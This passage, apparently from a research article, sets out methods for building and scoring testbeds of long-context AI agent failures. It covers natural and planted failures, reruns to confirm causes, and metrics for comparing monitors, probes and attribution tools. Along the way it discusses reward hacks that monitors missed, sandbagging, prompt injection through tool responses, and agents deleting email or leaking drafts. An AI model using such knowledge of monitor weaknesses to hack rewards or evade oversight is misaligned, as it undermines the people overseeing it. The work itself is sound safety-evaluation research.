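The probe is the best tool, but it ranks last when the tools are scored on failures that monitor A found. Monitor B also gains an advantage, although it wasn't used in the search. Adding failures found through complaints reduces the monitors' advantage but doesn't remove it, because the pooled set still contains every failure that monitor A caught. The ranking is correct only on the cases found through complaints. A collector should therefore record every route that found each case, and score a tool on cases from routes that don't depend on similar tools.

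It is still worth using several routes, because METR's monitors failed to flag a few obvious reward hacks that staff had found in other ways. Two independent routes can also be used to estimate the total number of failures, including those that both missed. In the example, users complained about 30 of the 60 failures that monitor A found, which suggests that they complain about half of all failures. They complained about 50 failures in all, so the total should be about 100. This estimate is too low if both routes tend to find the same conspicuous cases.

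Every way of collecting failures favors some kinds over others. A keyword search favors agents that write openly about what they are doing, and those are probably the easiest for a monitor to catch. A search for odd scores favors hacks that worked. Complaints depend on what users notice and choose to report. Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer objected to it, and they expect this to capture violated instructions better than small coding errors, which developers often fix without comment.

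Random audits avoid the problem because someone reads transcripts chosen by chance, whether or not anything flagged them, but such audits take a lot of time. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had seven experts spend more than 300 hours each to read and label a set of 2,790 transcripts from agents that do research on the web, which is at least 45 minutes of expert time per transcript. At that pace, if reward hacks occurred in 2.3% of runs, as in the GPT-5 evaluation, a random audit would need about 33 hours of reading for each one it found.

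Audits are therefore better for checking a search than for replacing it. One compromise is to read every flagged transcript and a random tenth of the others, then count each failure from the unflagged group ten times when scoring the tools. This corrects the bias on average, but a single unflagged failure then has a large effect on the scores.

### Confirming that it was a failure

A search returns many false alarms. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each coding session and extract episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, which produced 29,896 episodes. The researchers read 100 and found two common mistakes: GPT-5.4 sometimes flagged something that hadn't bothered the developer, and it sometimes reported agent errors that the log didn't show. They added a second pass in which GPT-5.4 checked whether the quoted evidence supported each claim, and 16,118 episodes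 remained. Two experts then reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

That is far more than METR found, but most of the episodes have little to do with long-context safety. About 38% of the episodes involve an agent breaking an explicit instruction, while Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3%, roughly 700, to the agent losing earlier context. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

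The procedure was also weakest on the longest sessions. To keep the input manageable, the researchers cut the middle out of long agent turns, keeping up to 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions but only 500 in very long ones. The extractor could easily have missed a failure if the evidence for it was in the text they cut.

A final result, right or wrong, doesn't settle whether the transcript contains an error. Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of the research runs that ended successfully, not counting failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes that the agent later corrected. Before anyone starts labelling, the collector has to decide whether a failure means a bad step or a bad outcome. METR chose the step and counted attempted reward hacks even if they didn't work.

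### Locating the cause by reading

People agree more often on what went wrong than on why. When two researchers on the coding study independently labelled 100 episodes, they gave the same symptoms in 79% of cases but the same causes in only 65%. GPT-5.4, which labelled the full set, matched the cause they settled on 72% of the time. Labellers could also answer that the cause was unclear from the log, and GPT-5.4 did so for about 27% of all episodes and half of those with faulty code. A testbed should include this option because without it a tool could earn credit for matching a labeller's guess.

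Collectors often use models to speed up the reading. In the research-agent study, two models from different developers proposed errors in each transcript, and the labelling screen highlighted these in red. Two experts then checked the proposals and could add other errors. This probably saved a lot of time, but it may also have drawn the experts' attention away from errors that both models missed. If so, monitors built on similar models would look better than they are, for the same reason as monitor B in the example.

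Tan and colleagues relied more on agreement between models. They ran Qwen3-4B on GAIA2, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated apps such as a calendar and a messaging service, and collected 300 failures with an average input of 12,374 tokens. Four models each proposed a token as the first wrong one, and a person checked the answer only if at least two agreed.

Tan and colleagues report agreement rates for their three other benchmarks, where inputs averaged between 54 and 169 tokens. At least two models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens no more than three apart in 87% to 89%. Chance agreement would have been between 1% and 8%. People approved 86% to 97% of the answers that met the looser standard. They say agreement was also above 86% on GAIA2, the only one of the four benchmarks with long inputs, but they leave it out of their detailed tables.

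Agreement between models also can't rule out a shared mistake. Four models that all treat the email about binning as suspicious would all name it as the cause of the deleted messages, whether or not it had any effect.

### Locating the cause by rerunning

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp argued that reading a finished transcript is not enough to distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Many labels, including those in the Who&When collection, identify the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome, but the labellers usually imagine that correction without trying it.

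Their own data show how easily a count can mislead. In a set of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the unsafe actions involved malicious text that arrived in a response from an outside service. But 84.6% of the tasks delivered the malicious text that way, so the figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design and is weak evidence that agents trust such responses too much.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose an experiment instead. The tester restores the run to a point before the failure, changes only the part of the history cited in the explanation as the cause, and lets the agent continue. The table shows a possible result for the inbox agent, with invented numbers and 20 reruns for each version of the history.

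| Change to the history before step 112 | Reruns in which the agent deletes without asking |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Remove the email about binning | 15 of 20 |
| Restate the rule about asking first | 2 of 20 |
| Replace the steps in between with neutral text of the same length | 15 of 20 |
| Replace the steps in between with a short neutral text | 4 of 20 |

Removing the email makes almost no difference, so it probably wasn't the cause. Restating the rule prevents most of the deletions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fresh reminder might stop the agent whatever had gone wrong. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses by whether acting on them fixes the run, also notes that an effective fix need not address the earliest cause. The last two rows are more informative. The problem persists with neutral text of the same length but largely disappears with a short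 text, which suggests that the cause is the distance between the rule and the request.

The row with no change is essential because agents behave partly at random. In four of the 20 reruns, the agent asked first even though nothing had changed, so a single successful rerun after a correction would prove little. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it, so the outcome can change for reasons unrelated to the step under test. *ReplayRCA* controls for this by restoring the run and repeating the original action as a placebo, as described in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026).

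A restored run can diverge from the original if the snapshot is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 points in a test environment whose tools fail at random, then compared restored copies with the original continuation. The copies diverged from the original at 9 of the 24 points when the tool failure rate was 5%, and at 20 points when it was 20%. Five copies of the same point always agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the divergence. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, and saving it removed every divergence.

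It is unclear how much this matters for labelling causes, because the final grade was the same in every comparison and a fixed script made the decisions instead of a language model. Closed models may pose a bigger problem. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a model hosted by another company, none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. Four pairs are very few, but they suggest that testers using hosted models will have to compare rates over many reruns instead of expecting an exact repeat.

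Some changes to the history also create situations that could never have occurred. If the agent mistakenly deleted 50 messages at step 90 and a tester removed the deletion only from the transcript, the agent would see a history that doesn't match the mailbox. The tester would also have to restore the messages or start from an earlier point.

Full reruns can also take many tokens. The inbox table requires 100 reruns for one failure. If each used 7.6 million tokens, the median for the long software tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, a single label would take 760 million. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) objects to full reruns because they use so many tokens and because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. It instead proposes editing the context at the decision in question and replaying from there. The inbox agent deletes the messages in its next step, so each rerun would need only about 60,000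 tokens, or 6 million in total. This method works less well for a mistake whose effects appear 50 steps later.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept labels from reruns, or from a method that uses fewer resources if it has been validated on a representative set of rerun cases. The second option seems the most practical for a testbed. People could label every failure by reading, and the collector could rerun a random subset to check how often their labels match the rerun results.

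### Adding harmless cases

Harmless transcripts need the same care as failures. METR's dataset includes 1,014 runs that people reviewed and confirmed as harmless, and another 8,229 that METR only presumed were harmless. METR estimates that 6% of the presumed labels are wrong. That would be about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of confirmed natural reward hacks, and a monitor that correctly flagged one of them would lose points. METR therefore used only the reviewed runs to test its monitors.

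The harmless runs should also resemble the failures in task, length and model. If the failures come from long, difficult tasks and the harmless runs from short, easy ones, a tool could score well just by detecting difficulty. The test in *hacktrace* (2026), which covers reward hacking in programming, avoids this by comparing good and bad runs of the same problem. It measures how often a monitor gives the bad run the higher score, then averages across problems. Only 239 of the 315 test problems had runs of both kinds, so about a quarter were excluded.

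The collector can often get a match for a natural failure by rerunning the same task until the agent succeeds. Someone still has to read the successful run, because many of the successful research runs contained errors.

### Recording what dropped out

A tool's requirements can rule out most of the failures collected. Contrastive attribution needs a wrong token and a right one to compare, and Tan and colleagues found such a pair for only 51 of the 300 GAIA2 failures (17.0%). They looked for the right token among the model's ten most likely tokens at the position of the wrong one, then among those of a larger model in the same series, and finally chose one by hand.

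The table gives their reported losses at each stage. These add up to 85% instead of the expected 83%, so they are approximate. The last column is inferred from the requirements.

| Requirement | Failures lost | Failures likely to go missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output comes to an end | 12% | Runs in which the model repeats itself or never stops |
| Labellers can identify the first wrong token | 5% | Runs that drift off course gradually |
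| A different token brings the run back on course | 68% | Failures with several causes, or tasks beyond the model's ability |
| The model clearly preferred the wrong token | 0% | Near ties between the two tokens |

In each of the 51 remaining cases, a single choice decided the outcome. In that respect the cases resemble planted failures, and they suit a method that explains a single choice. Ranking tools on these cases alone would hide any advantage monitors have on gradual failures. The ranking could also agree closely with one from a planted testbed simply because the requirement had removed the failures on which the two rankings would differ.

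The strictest requirement may not be necessary. Tan and colleagues tried three other correct tokens for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same. Twelve cases are too few to be sure, but a looser rule might keep many more failures without changing the attributions much.

Length limits can do similar damage. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined reward hacking data from eleven sources, including MALT, and tested six models as monitors on part of it. It left out every transcript longer than 32,000 tokens, which removes many of the cases that matter most for a long-context comparison. On the remaining transcripts, the four strongest monitors with full results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long sequences of tool use than on the others. The sources also differed in task and type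 of behavior, so length may explain only part of the gap.

Poor records cause other losses. Wang and colleagues found errors in 1,890 of their 2,790 research runs but kept only 1,000 for their benchmark. They dropped runs with missing logs, incomplete tool output or errors that nobody could verify from the transcript, and they thinned out common types of error. These choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but they make its mix of failures differ from what users encounter. Rerunning excludes still more runs, since a collector can rerun only those that can be restored.

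A useful record would list every confirmed failure, the methods that found it, the tools that could process it and the reason for any exclusion. The collector could then rank the tools twice, once on the cases they can all process and once on every confirmed failure, counting any case a tool can't process as a miss. If the rankings differ, the tools' input requirements are affecting the result.

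## Building planted failures to match the natural ones

Once natural failures have been collected, a tester can build planted ones to compare with them. If the two sets also differ in subject, length or model, any of these differences could change the ranking of the tools. For example, METR's natural reward hacks and prompted sandbagging were different behaviors, and Xu and Gao's test set contained no natural coding failures.

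A paired design removes most of these differences, and researchers have used one to compare artificial and real software bugs. For each natural failure, the tester builds one or more planted failures with the same model, the same kind of task, a context of about the same length and a cause at about the same depth. The tester keeps only the planted failures whose inserted cause changes the outcome.

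### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to send a confidential draft to a project's reviewers. About 30% of the way through its record, it opens an old contact list that includes Dana, a contractor. Halfway through, a colleague asks it to send the draft to everyone on the contact list. A little later, a company-wide notice lists Dana among the people who have left. The agent emails Dana the draft anyway.

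Reruns show that the list and the message were jointly responsible. The table sets this natural failure beside a planted counterpart, with invented numbers.

| | Natural failure | Planted counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Send out a draft for project A | Send out a draft for project B |
| Length of the record | 60,000 tokens | 58,000 tokens |
| Cause | Old contact list at 30%, colleague's message at 50% | One sentence in the meeting notes at 30%: "Dana should receive every draft" |
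| Reason not to send it | Notice at 65% that Dana has left | The same notice at 65% |
| Dana gets the draft, cause present | 14 of 20 reruns | 15 of 20 reruns |
| Dana gets the draft, cause removed | 1 of 20 without the list, 3 of 20 without the message | 0 of 20 |

To build the counterpart, the tester takes a successful run by the same model on project B and restores it to the point just before the agent opens the meeting notes. The tester adds the sentence about Dana to the notes and lets the agent continue. An agent that reads the sentence might mention Dana several times before sending the email, and a monitor could use those mentions. Pasting the sentence into the finished record would be quicker, but every later step would come from an agent that had never read it.

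The tester also makes a harmless version of the same notes by adding "Priya should receive every draft", where Priya is a current reviewer. A probe then can't score well just by detecting an added sentence.

One run with the needle and one without are too few to show that the needle changed the outcome. If the agent makes the mistake in 10% of runs anyway, a needle with no effect has a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) of appearing to cause a failure. A tester who tried 1,000 such needles would accept about 90 of them and wrongly label each as the cause of a failure. Single runs can serve as a first screen, but the needles that pass need repeated runs.

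The needle should also be about as strong as the natural cause. The natural causes in this example produce the failure about 70% of the time. Keeping only needles that produce it every time would fill the testbed with blunt instructions that are stronger than those causes.

An ignored rule, like the one in the inbox case, needs a different procedure because removing the rule wouldn't prevent the failure. The tester can place a similar rule at the start of another long inbox session, then run the agent with the full history and with a much shorter one. The case qualifies if the agent usually breaks the rule after the long history and usually obeys it after the short one.

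### Why a close match in wording may not be enough

A planted error can look just like a natural one and still be much easier to detect. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to detect their own mistakes in multiplication and Sudoku. They put artificial errors into a fifth of the worked solutions and followed each error with an acknowledgment of the mistake and the correct step. They then cut off new solutions just after an error and checked whether the model flagged it.

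The Sudoku model based on Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of new artificial errors but only 8% of natural ones, which came from a copy of the same base model trained on correct solutions alone. On multiplication, the recognition rate dropped from 83% for artificial errors to 20% for natural ones with the model based on Gemma 3, and from 100% to 78% with the one based on Qwen2.5.

The artificial multiplication errors closely resembled natural ones. Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial errors for each of 100 natural errors, and at least one draw exactly matched the natural error more than 95% of the time. They conclude that natural errors depend on the context in which a model makes them, and that their random errors did not reproduce this dependence.

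Of these studies, this one comes closest to a paired test of error detection, although the solutions were short and the models themselves served as the detectors. The models were also judging mistakes they were prone to make, so a monitor built on a different model might show a smaller drop. Even so, the result is a reason to plant a cause and let the agent make its own mistake, rather than write the mistake into the record.

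### Changing one feature at a time

The planted and natural failures about Dana still differ in several ways. The natural one has two causes, and colleagues wrote both for ordinary reasons. If the tools rank differently on the two sets, the tester can use intermediate versions, each changing one feature, to find out which difference is responsible.

The first and simplest version puts the sentence about Dana in a long series of unrelated essays, followed by the request to send the draft. The second puts the sentence about Dana in the real record of project B instead. The third splits the cause into two sentences, "Every draft goes to the review group" and "Dana is in the review group". The fourth copies the old contact list and the colleague's message from project A into project B's record. The fifth is the original failure.

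The table gives invented results for three tools. Each figure is the share of cases in which the tool's first guess is a labelled cause. When a cause has two parts, guessing either one counts as correct.

| Version | Change from the row above | Single-text contribution | Probe trained on needles | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One needle in unrelated essays | – | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| One needle in a real record | Surroundings | 85% | 80% | 70% |
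| Two partial needles in a real record | Number of causes | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Natural causes moved into that record | Wording | 35% | 30% | 60% |
| Original natural failure | Everything else | 30% | 25% | 50% |

Putting the needle in a real record lowers every score by ten points but leaves the order unchanged. Single-text contribution then drops from first to last when the cause is split in two, so its lead depended on there being a single sufficient cause. The probe drops from first to last when natural wording replaces the needles, which suggests it had learned the tester's writing style. The monitor ends up first, although its score has fallen by 30 points.

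If the order instead changes only in the last row, the cause could be a feature the tester hadn't reproduced, such as the agent's own remarks about the contact list in between. It could also be how the collector chose or labelled the natural failures.

A matching step can change more than the tester intends. Splitting a needle into two partial needles usually also puts the evidence further apart, and *Not All Needles Are Found* reports that four models performed much worse when the relevant evidence was dispersed. The tester can separate the effect of splitting from the effect of distance by adding a version in which the partial needles sit side by side.

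The arrangement of a particular record can also affect the result. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) addresses this in a test of models by using two-part needles and generating a new haystack for every trial. Its ten needles are enough for testing models, but a probe trained on so few could simply learn to recognize them.

The effect of one feature may also depend on another. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, by Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), shows this for training data. They trained models on artificial long-context examples, varying the needles and their surroundings separately, and tested the models on real examples. The table gives Llama 3 8B's F1 scores on one question-answering task after this training. F1 measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

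| Names in the needle | Repeated filler around it | Varied text around it |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Invented four-character names | 0.47 | 0.49 |

More realistic surroundings lowered the score when the needles had real names and raised it slightly when they had invented ones. The most realistic combination scored lowest, below the 0.45 the model scored without such training. Training on real data gave 0.83. The best combination differed for other tasks, so a tester can't assume that each increase in realism brings the results closer to those on natural failures.

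The chain of versions in the Dana example covers only one route from the needle to the natural failure. Surroundings, number of causes and wording can each be artificial or natural, which makes eight combinations. If running all eight would take too long, the tester can repeat the chain with the steps in another order. A tool whose performance drops at the wording step in both chains probably depends on wording.

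### Which needles resemble real tasks

There is more evidence on the related question of whether artificial long-context tasks rank language models in the same order as real ones. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two rankings for 35 models trained to follow instructions, using inputs of 128,000 tokens. It used Spearman's rho, a measure of rank agreement that runs from −1 to 1. No artificial task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the real ones.

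The plain needle test did poorly partly because most models found either nearly every needle or almost none, so their scores were too similar to rank them well. Surrounding the needle with similar decoys spread the scores out and brought the ranking closer to the real rankings. Asking models to answer questions from retrieved passages worked even better.

Adding decoys doesn't guarantee that scores will differ between methods, however. *CoPE* (2026), which compares ways of adapting models to longer inputs, found that every method scored nearly perfectly on needle tests with and without decoys at 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The same methods differed considerably on real tasks.

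Scores on a harder needle task can closely track scores on real tasks. In *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) hid labelled questions in long documents, and models had to find the right one and answer it. Across 11 open models, scores on this task had a correlation of 0.95 with the average of three real benchmarks. A version with decoys reached 0.94, so decoys didn't improve the correlation once the basic task was hard enough. Another artificial benchmark, OOLONG-synth, reached only 0.17.

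*SYNC*, by Cao, Zou and Wang (2025), makes a more modest case for artificial tasks. In its most predictive task, a model must find the shortest path between two points in a network whose links are scattered through a long text. Across 14 models, this task's average correlation with the real ones was 0.57. Cao and colleagues conclude that their tasks can predict real-world performance, but a needle test with several values to find did almost as well, at 0.56.

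The real tasks had an average correlation of only 0.51 with one another, so no single artificial task could have matched all of them closely. Xiao and colleagues compared their needle with an average over real benchmarks, which smooths out these differences and may explain part of their higher correlation. Natural failures may vary just as much, so one planted testbed might match how tools rank on ignored rules but not on outdated documents.

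The text around the needle also matters. *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) filled the context with Wikipedia articles that a search system had ranked highly for the question. At the longer lengths, articles chosen by similarity of meaning distracted 11 of 12 models more than articles chosen by shared keywords. The effect of article order varied by model. If a natural failure involves retrieved documents, the tester should therefore fill the planted record using the same search system and keep the documents in the order it returned them.

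Li and colleagues also had models search in several rounds, rewriting the question and summarizing their findings each time. GPT-5 mini did about as well as GPT-5 in a single round but much worse when it had to continue for two or three rounds. A needle in a fixed document can't reproduce this failure, because the misleading text comes from the model itself. This is another reason to let the agent continue after the insertion.

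For *WildTrace*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) search incident reports and novels for facts that already depend on one another, then write a question that requires all of them, without inserting anything into the text. In one novel of about 950,000 tokens, the relevant passages lie around 9% and 80% of the way through. The best of 18 models earned 75.3% of the available credit.

Scores also depended on how the facts fit together. The models averaged 70% when several clues pointed to one answer and 49% when they had to work out what would have happened under different circumstances. So "several partial causes" may be too broad a category for planted failures, which should also combine their causes the way natural ones do. *WildTrace* reports no comparison with needle tests, so it doesn't show whether needles would have ranked the 18 models differently.

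### From ranking models to ranking tools

These studies all rank models by how well they use a long input. None ranks diagnostic tools, and the correlations can't be carried over to them. Language models differ in general ability, which raises or lowers their scores on many tasks together. In one model series that Xiao and colleagues tested, for example, the version with 7 billion parameters scored 5% on the needle task and the version with 32 billion scored 58%. Attribution methods, probes and monitors have no comparable factor that moves their scores together, so their rankings on planted and natural failures could agree much less than the rankings of models do.

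Difficulty may not carry over from the model to the diagnostic tool either. A decoy that stops a model from finding a fact might not mislead an attribution method, which measures the effect of each passage on the output. A blunt needle could likewise be easy for a monitor to find even if the agent nearly always falls for it.

The point about spread does apply to tools, because if five tools all find 98% to 100% of the needles, their order is mostly luck. The finding that rankings differ across real tasks is also a good reason to report tool rankings separately for different kinds of natural failure.

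The work on training data suggests a further test for tools that read a model's internals. Zhao and colleagues studied retrieval heads, the parts of a model that find a passage in the context and copy from it. After artificial training, a model did better on the real task when the retrieval heads it used more closely matched those it used after real training. But performance still varied widely among models with equally similar heads.

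A tester could check in the same way whether planted and natural failures involve the same parts of the agent's model. If they don't, there would be less reason to expect a probe trained on one kind of failure to work on the other, though the probe might fail even if they do. Nobody appears to have tried this check on diagnostic tools.

### Design faults and how to find them

Even a matched needle can be recognizable as inserted text. Chen and colleagues list position, word overlap, density of evidence and mismatched style as possible cues. The table gives checks for these and other faults. The first three use deliberately crude tools, which should perform poorly if the testbed is sound.

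| Fault | Check | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted text has its own style | Train a word-based classifier to separate inserted passages from original ones | It succeeds on needles that it didn't train on |
| Needles sit in a typical place | Always guess that place | The guess is right much more often on planted failures than on natural ones |
| The needle repeats the words of the wrong action | Pick the passage that shares the most words with the action | This does about as well as the attribution methods |
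| The needle has no effect | Rerun without it | The agent fails just as often |
| One "partial" cause is enough | Rerun with each part alone | The agent fails with only one of them |
| The failure doesn't depend on the record | Give the agent only the final request | It still fails |
| The tester reuses a few needles | Keep some needles out of the probe's training | The probe does much worse on those |
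| The testbed is too easy or too hard | Compare the scores of all the tools | Nearly all are close to 100% or to zero |

The three checks on causes resemble those that Chen and colleagues used on their questions. They removed each clue in turn, tried each clue alone, and asked strong models to answer without the document. The last check rejected 38% of the candidates. After all checks and reviews, 481 of 3,506 (13.7%) remained. If planted failures survived at the same rate, a tester who wanted four counterparts for each of 50 natural failures would need about 1,460 attempts.

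To check for style, the tester should run the classifier on needles whose wording was not in its training data, because it could otherwise succeed by memorizing them. Harmless twins stop a probe from separating failed records from harmless ones by style, but a monitor looking for the cause within a failed record could still pick the one passage that looks out of place. Adding a harmless sentence by the same writer to the failed record would give the monitor two such passages, only one of which is the cause.

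Natural causes can be conspicuous too, as when an old contact list looks different from the messages around it, so a classifier that detects some needles doesn't prove that the testbed is faulty. The tester should run the same kind of classifier on natural causes, training and testing it on different cases. If its AUROC is 0.95 for needles and 0.60 for natural causes, the needles are too easy to spot and need rewriting. If it is about 0.60 for both, the needles are no more conspicuous than the causes they stand in for, at least to a classifier that only counts words.

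## Scoring unlike tools on one scale

Even on matched testbeds, the tools produce different kinds of output. To rank them together, a tester has to convert each output into an answer to the same question. That question can be which part of a failed run led to the failure (locating the cause) or which runs failed and which were harmless (detecting a failure).

| Tool's output | Converted to locate the cause | Converted to detect a failure | What the conversion loses |
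|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: a score per token or passage | Add up the scores in each step and rank the steps | No good conversion | Positive and negative scores can cancel; long steps gain from having more tokens |
| Probe: a score per step | Rank the steps by score | Take the highest score in the run | A slow build-up disappears; long runs have more chances of a high score |
| Monitor: a verdict, sometimes with a step | Ask for a ranked list of steps | Ask for a probability of failure | The explanation, which may be the most useful part |

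Attribution methods explain an output that someone has already identified as wrong, and they would also produce a top passage for a harmless email. Leaving them out of the detection ranking is better than inventing a score for them, so only a locating test can rank all three families together.

Even then, the tools may point to different parts of the same failure. In the inbox case, an attribution method might pick the email about binning, a probe might react to the deletion, and a monitor could name either. The testbed should record both the source of the failure and the action in which it appeared, and the tester should tell each monitor which one to name.

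That instruction can change a score a lot. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service agents that mostly failed by giving up, and their labels put the error at the step where the agent gave up. On one set of airline runs, Mistral Small 24B, used as a monitor, named that step 41% of the time, and 85% of the time after they explained the labelling rule in its prompt.

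A tester could avoid such disagreements by scoring only which agent was at fault, but that would lose too much information about whether a tool can find the faulty step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of the longer Who&When runs but the right step in only 6.90%.

For detection, a yes-or-no verdict allows only one trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. The same Mistral model labeled 99% of the customer-service runs as failures. Naagarajan and Streif then scored each run by the probability the model gave to that verdict. This produced 642 different scores for 660 runs, but they ranked the runs no better than chance.

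Extracting a probability can also introduce errors. A common shortcut uses the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this on models choosing the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 models did not start with a verdict in 12% to 49% of cases. When first-token probabilities were used anyway in those cases, swapping the order of the two responses changed the choice 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the model wrote its answer first. Accuracy hardly changed in most conditions, so a tester who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

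### Five measures on five failed transcripts

Suppose a testbed has transcripts of five failed runs and 20 harmless ones. A monitor and a probe each rank the steps of every failed run and score all 25 runs by how likely each is to have failed. The table shows invented results for the failed runs.

| Failed run | Rank of the true cause: monitor | Rank of the true cause: probe | Harmless runs with a higher score: monitor | Harmless runs with a higher score: probe |
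|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 4 |

Hit@1 is the share of failed runs in which the tool's first guess is the labelled cause, and Hit@5 is the share in which the cause is among its first five. The monitor scores 60% on both, because it ranks the cause either first or far down the list. The probe scores 20% on Hit@1 and 100% on Hit@5.

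Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit for a near miss:

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of failed runs and $r_i$ is the rank of the true cause in run $i$. The monitor gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/8 + 1/9)/5, or 0.65, and the probe gets (1/2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2)/5, or 0.57.

To compute AUROC, the tester pairs every failed run with every harmless one and finds the fraction of the 100 pairs in which the failed run has the higher score, counting a tie as half. The monitor gets 22 pairs wrong, so its AUROC is 0.78. The probe gets 12 wrong and scores 0.88.

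The last measure is the share of failures caught at a fixed 5% false-alarm rate. With 20 harmless runs, that rate allows one false alarm, so a tool catches a failed run if at most one harmless run has a higher score. The monitor catches three of the five failures, and the probe catches one.

| Measure | Monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | **60%** | 20% |
| Hit@5 | 60% | **100%** |
| Mean reciprocal rank | **0.65** | 0.57 |
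| AUROC | 0.78 | **0.88** |
| Failures caught at 5% false alarms | **60%** | 20% |

The monitor is excellent on three runs and far off on the other two, while the probe is roughly right on all five. A developer should choose between Hit@1 and Hit@5 according to whether they will check one step or five. For a team that has to investigate every alarm, the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate matters more than AUROC, which also depends on how well a tool sorts runs that would never trigger an alarm.

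When failures are rare, even a seemingly low false-alarm rate can give a team far more false alarms than real ones. Naagarajan and Streif calculated that if 1% of runs failed and their detector flagged 10% of the harmless ones, only 6% of its alarms would be real.

Failures mislabelled as harmless also distort scores more at a strict threshold. If 6% of the runs labelled harmless were mislabelled, as METR estimated for its unreviewed runs, a perfect detector would use up its 5% false-positive allowance on them and appear to miss about one failure in six.

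Studies sometimes use the same name for different measures. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds the faulty step from a model's activations. The paper's AUROC compares faulty steps with other steps from failed runs, so it measures how well a tool locates the cause of a failure and doesn't measure detection.

### Published results that depend on the measure

The same reversal occurs in real data. *CatchBench* scored language models as monitors on 126 failed runs from Who&When. GPT-5.5's first guess was right in 57 runs and DeepSeek-R1's in 51, but DeepSeek-R1 had the right step among its first three guesses in 95 runs and GPT-5.5 in 84. GPT-5.5's six-run lead on first guesses could easily be chance, so these results don't establish which model's first guess is more accurate.

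Sometimes two tools keep the same order from Hit@1 to Hit@5, but the gap between them nearly disappears. On 85 runs from a system that assembles its own team of agents, ReCast's Hit@1 was 35.69%, against 18.82% for MASPrism, a tool that traces errors using a model's attention. Their Hit@5 scores were 78.04% and 75.29%, so a developer willing to read five steps would do almost as well with MASPrism as with ReCast.

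When a failure has several causes, the tester also has to decide how much credit to give a partly right answer. Xu and Gao examined Aegis, a benchmark for identifying all the faulty agents in a conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on F1, which gives partial credit, while a rule that blamed every agent scored 49.2%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted as correct, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the rule scored 1.5%.

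A tester should therefore choose one main measure for each task before seeing any results, use it on both testbeds, and report the other measures alongside it. The tester should choose the method of averaging over kinds of failure in the same way, since mean score and mean rank can produce different winners in software fault finding too.

### Correcting for chance

Random guessing has an expected Hit@1 equal to the average of $1/n$ over the runs in a testbed, where $n$ is the number of steps in a run. In Jin and colleagues' tests, random guessing scored 16.40% on the shorter Who&When runs and 5.75% on the longer ones.

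Suppose a tool recognizes the cause in a share $k$ of runs and guesses at random in the rest. If guessing succeeds with probability $c$, the tool's score is

$$s=k+(1-k)\,c$$

Suppose a tool identifies the faulty step in a fraction $k$ of runs and guesses uniformly among the steps in the rest. With $k$ = 30%, it would score 47.5% on planted runs of four steps and 31.4% on natural runs of 50 steps. A reader could mistake this drop for evidence that natural failures are harder, although the tool's ability hasn't changed. Solving for $k$ gives the corrected score, $(s-c)/(1-c)$, where $s$ is the raw score and $c$ is the score expected from guessing alone. The corrected score is 30% on both testbeds.

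Looser measures need larger corrections. For example, any tool scores 100% on Hit@5 when a run has only five steps. *FALAT* (2026), which traces errors back through an agent's run, gives credit for near misses on long runs but leaves out the shorter Who&When runs (at most ten steps) because their scores would be inflated.

A tool can also sometimes beat random guessing without reading anything. On three of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of customer-service runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because the labels put most errors where the agent gave up. When they kept only the failures where replaying the run confirmed a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

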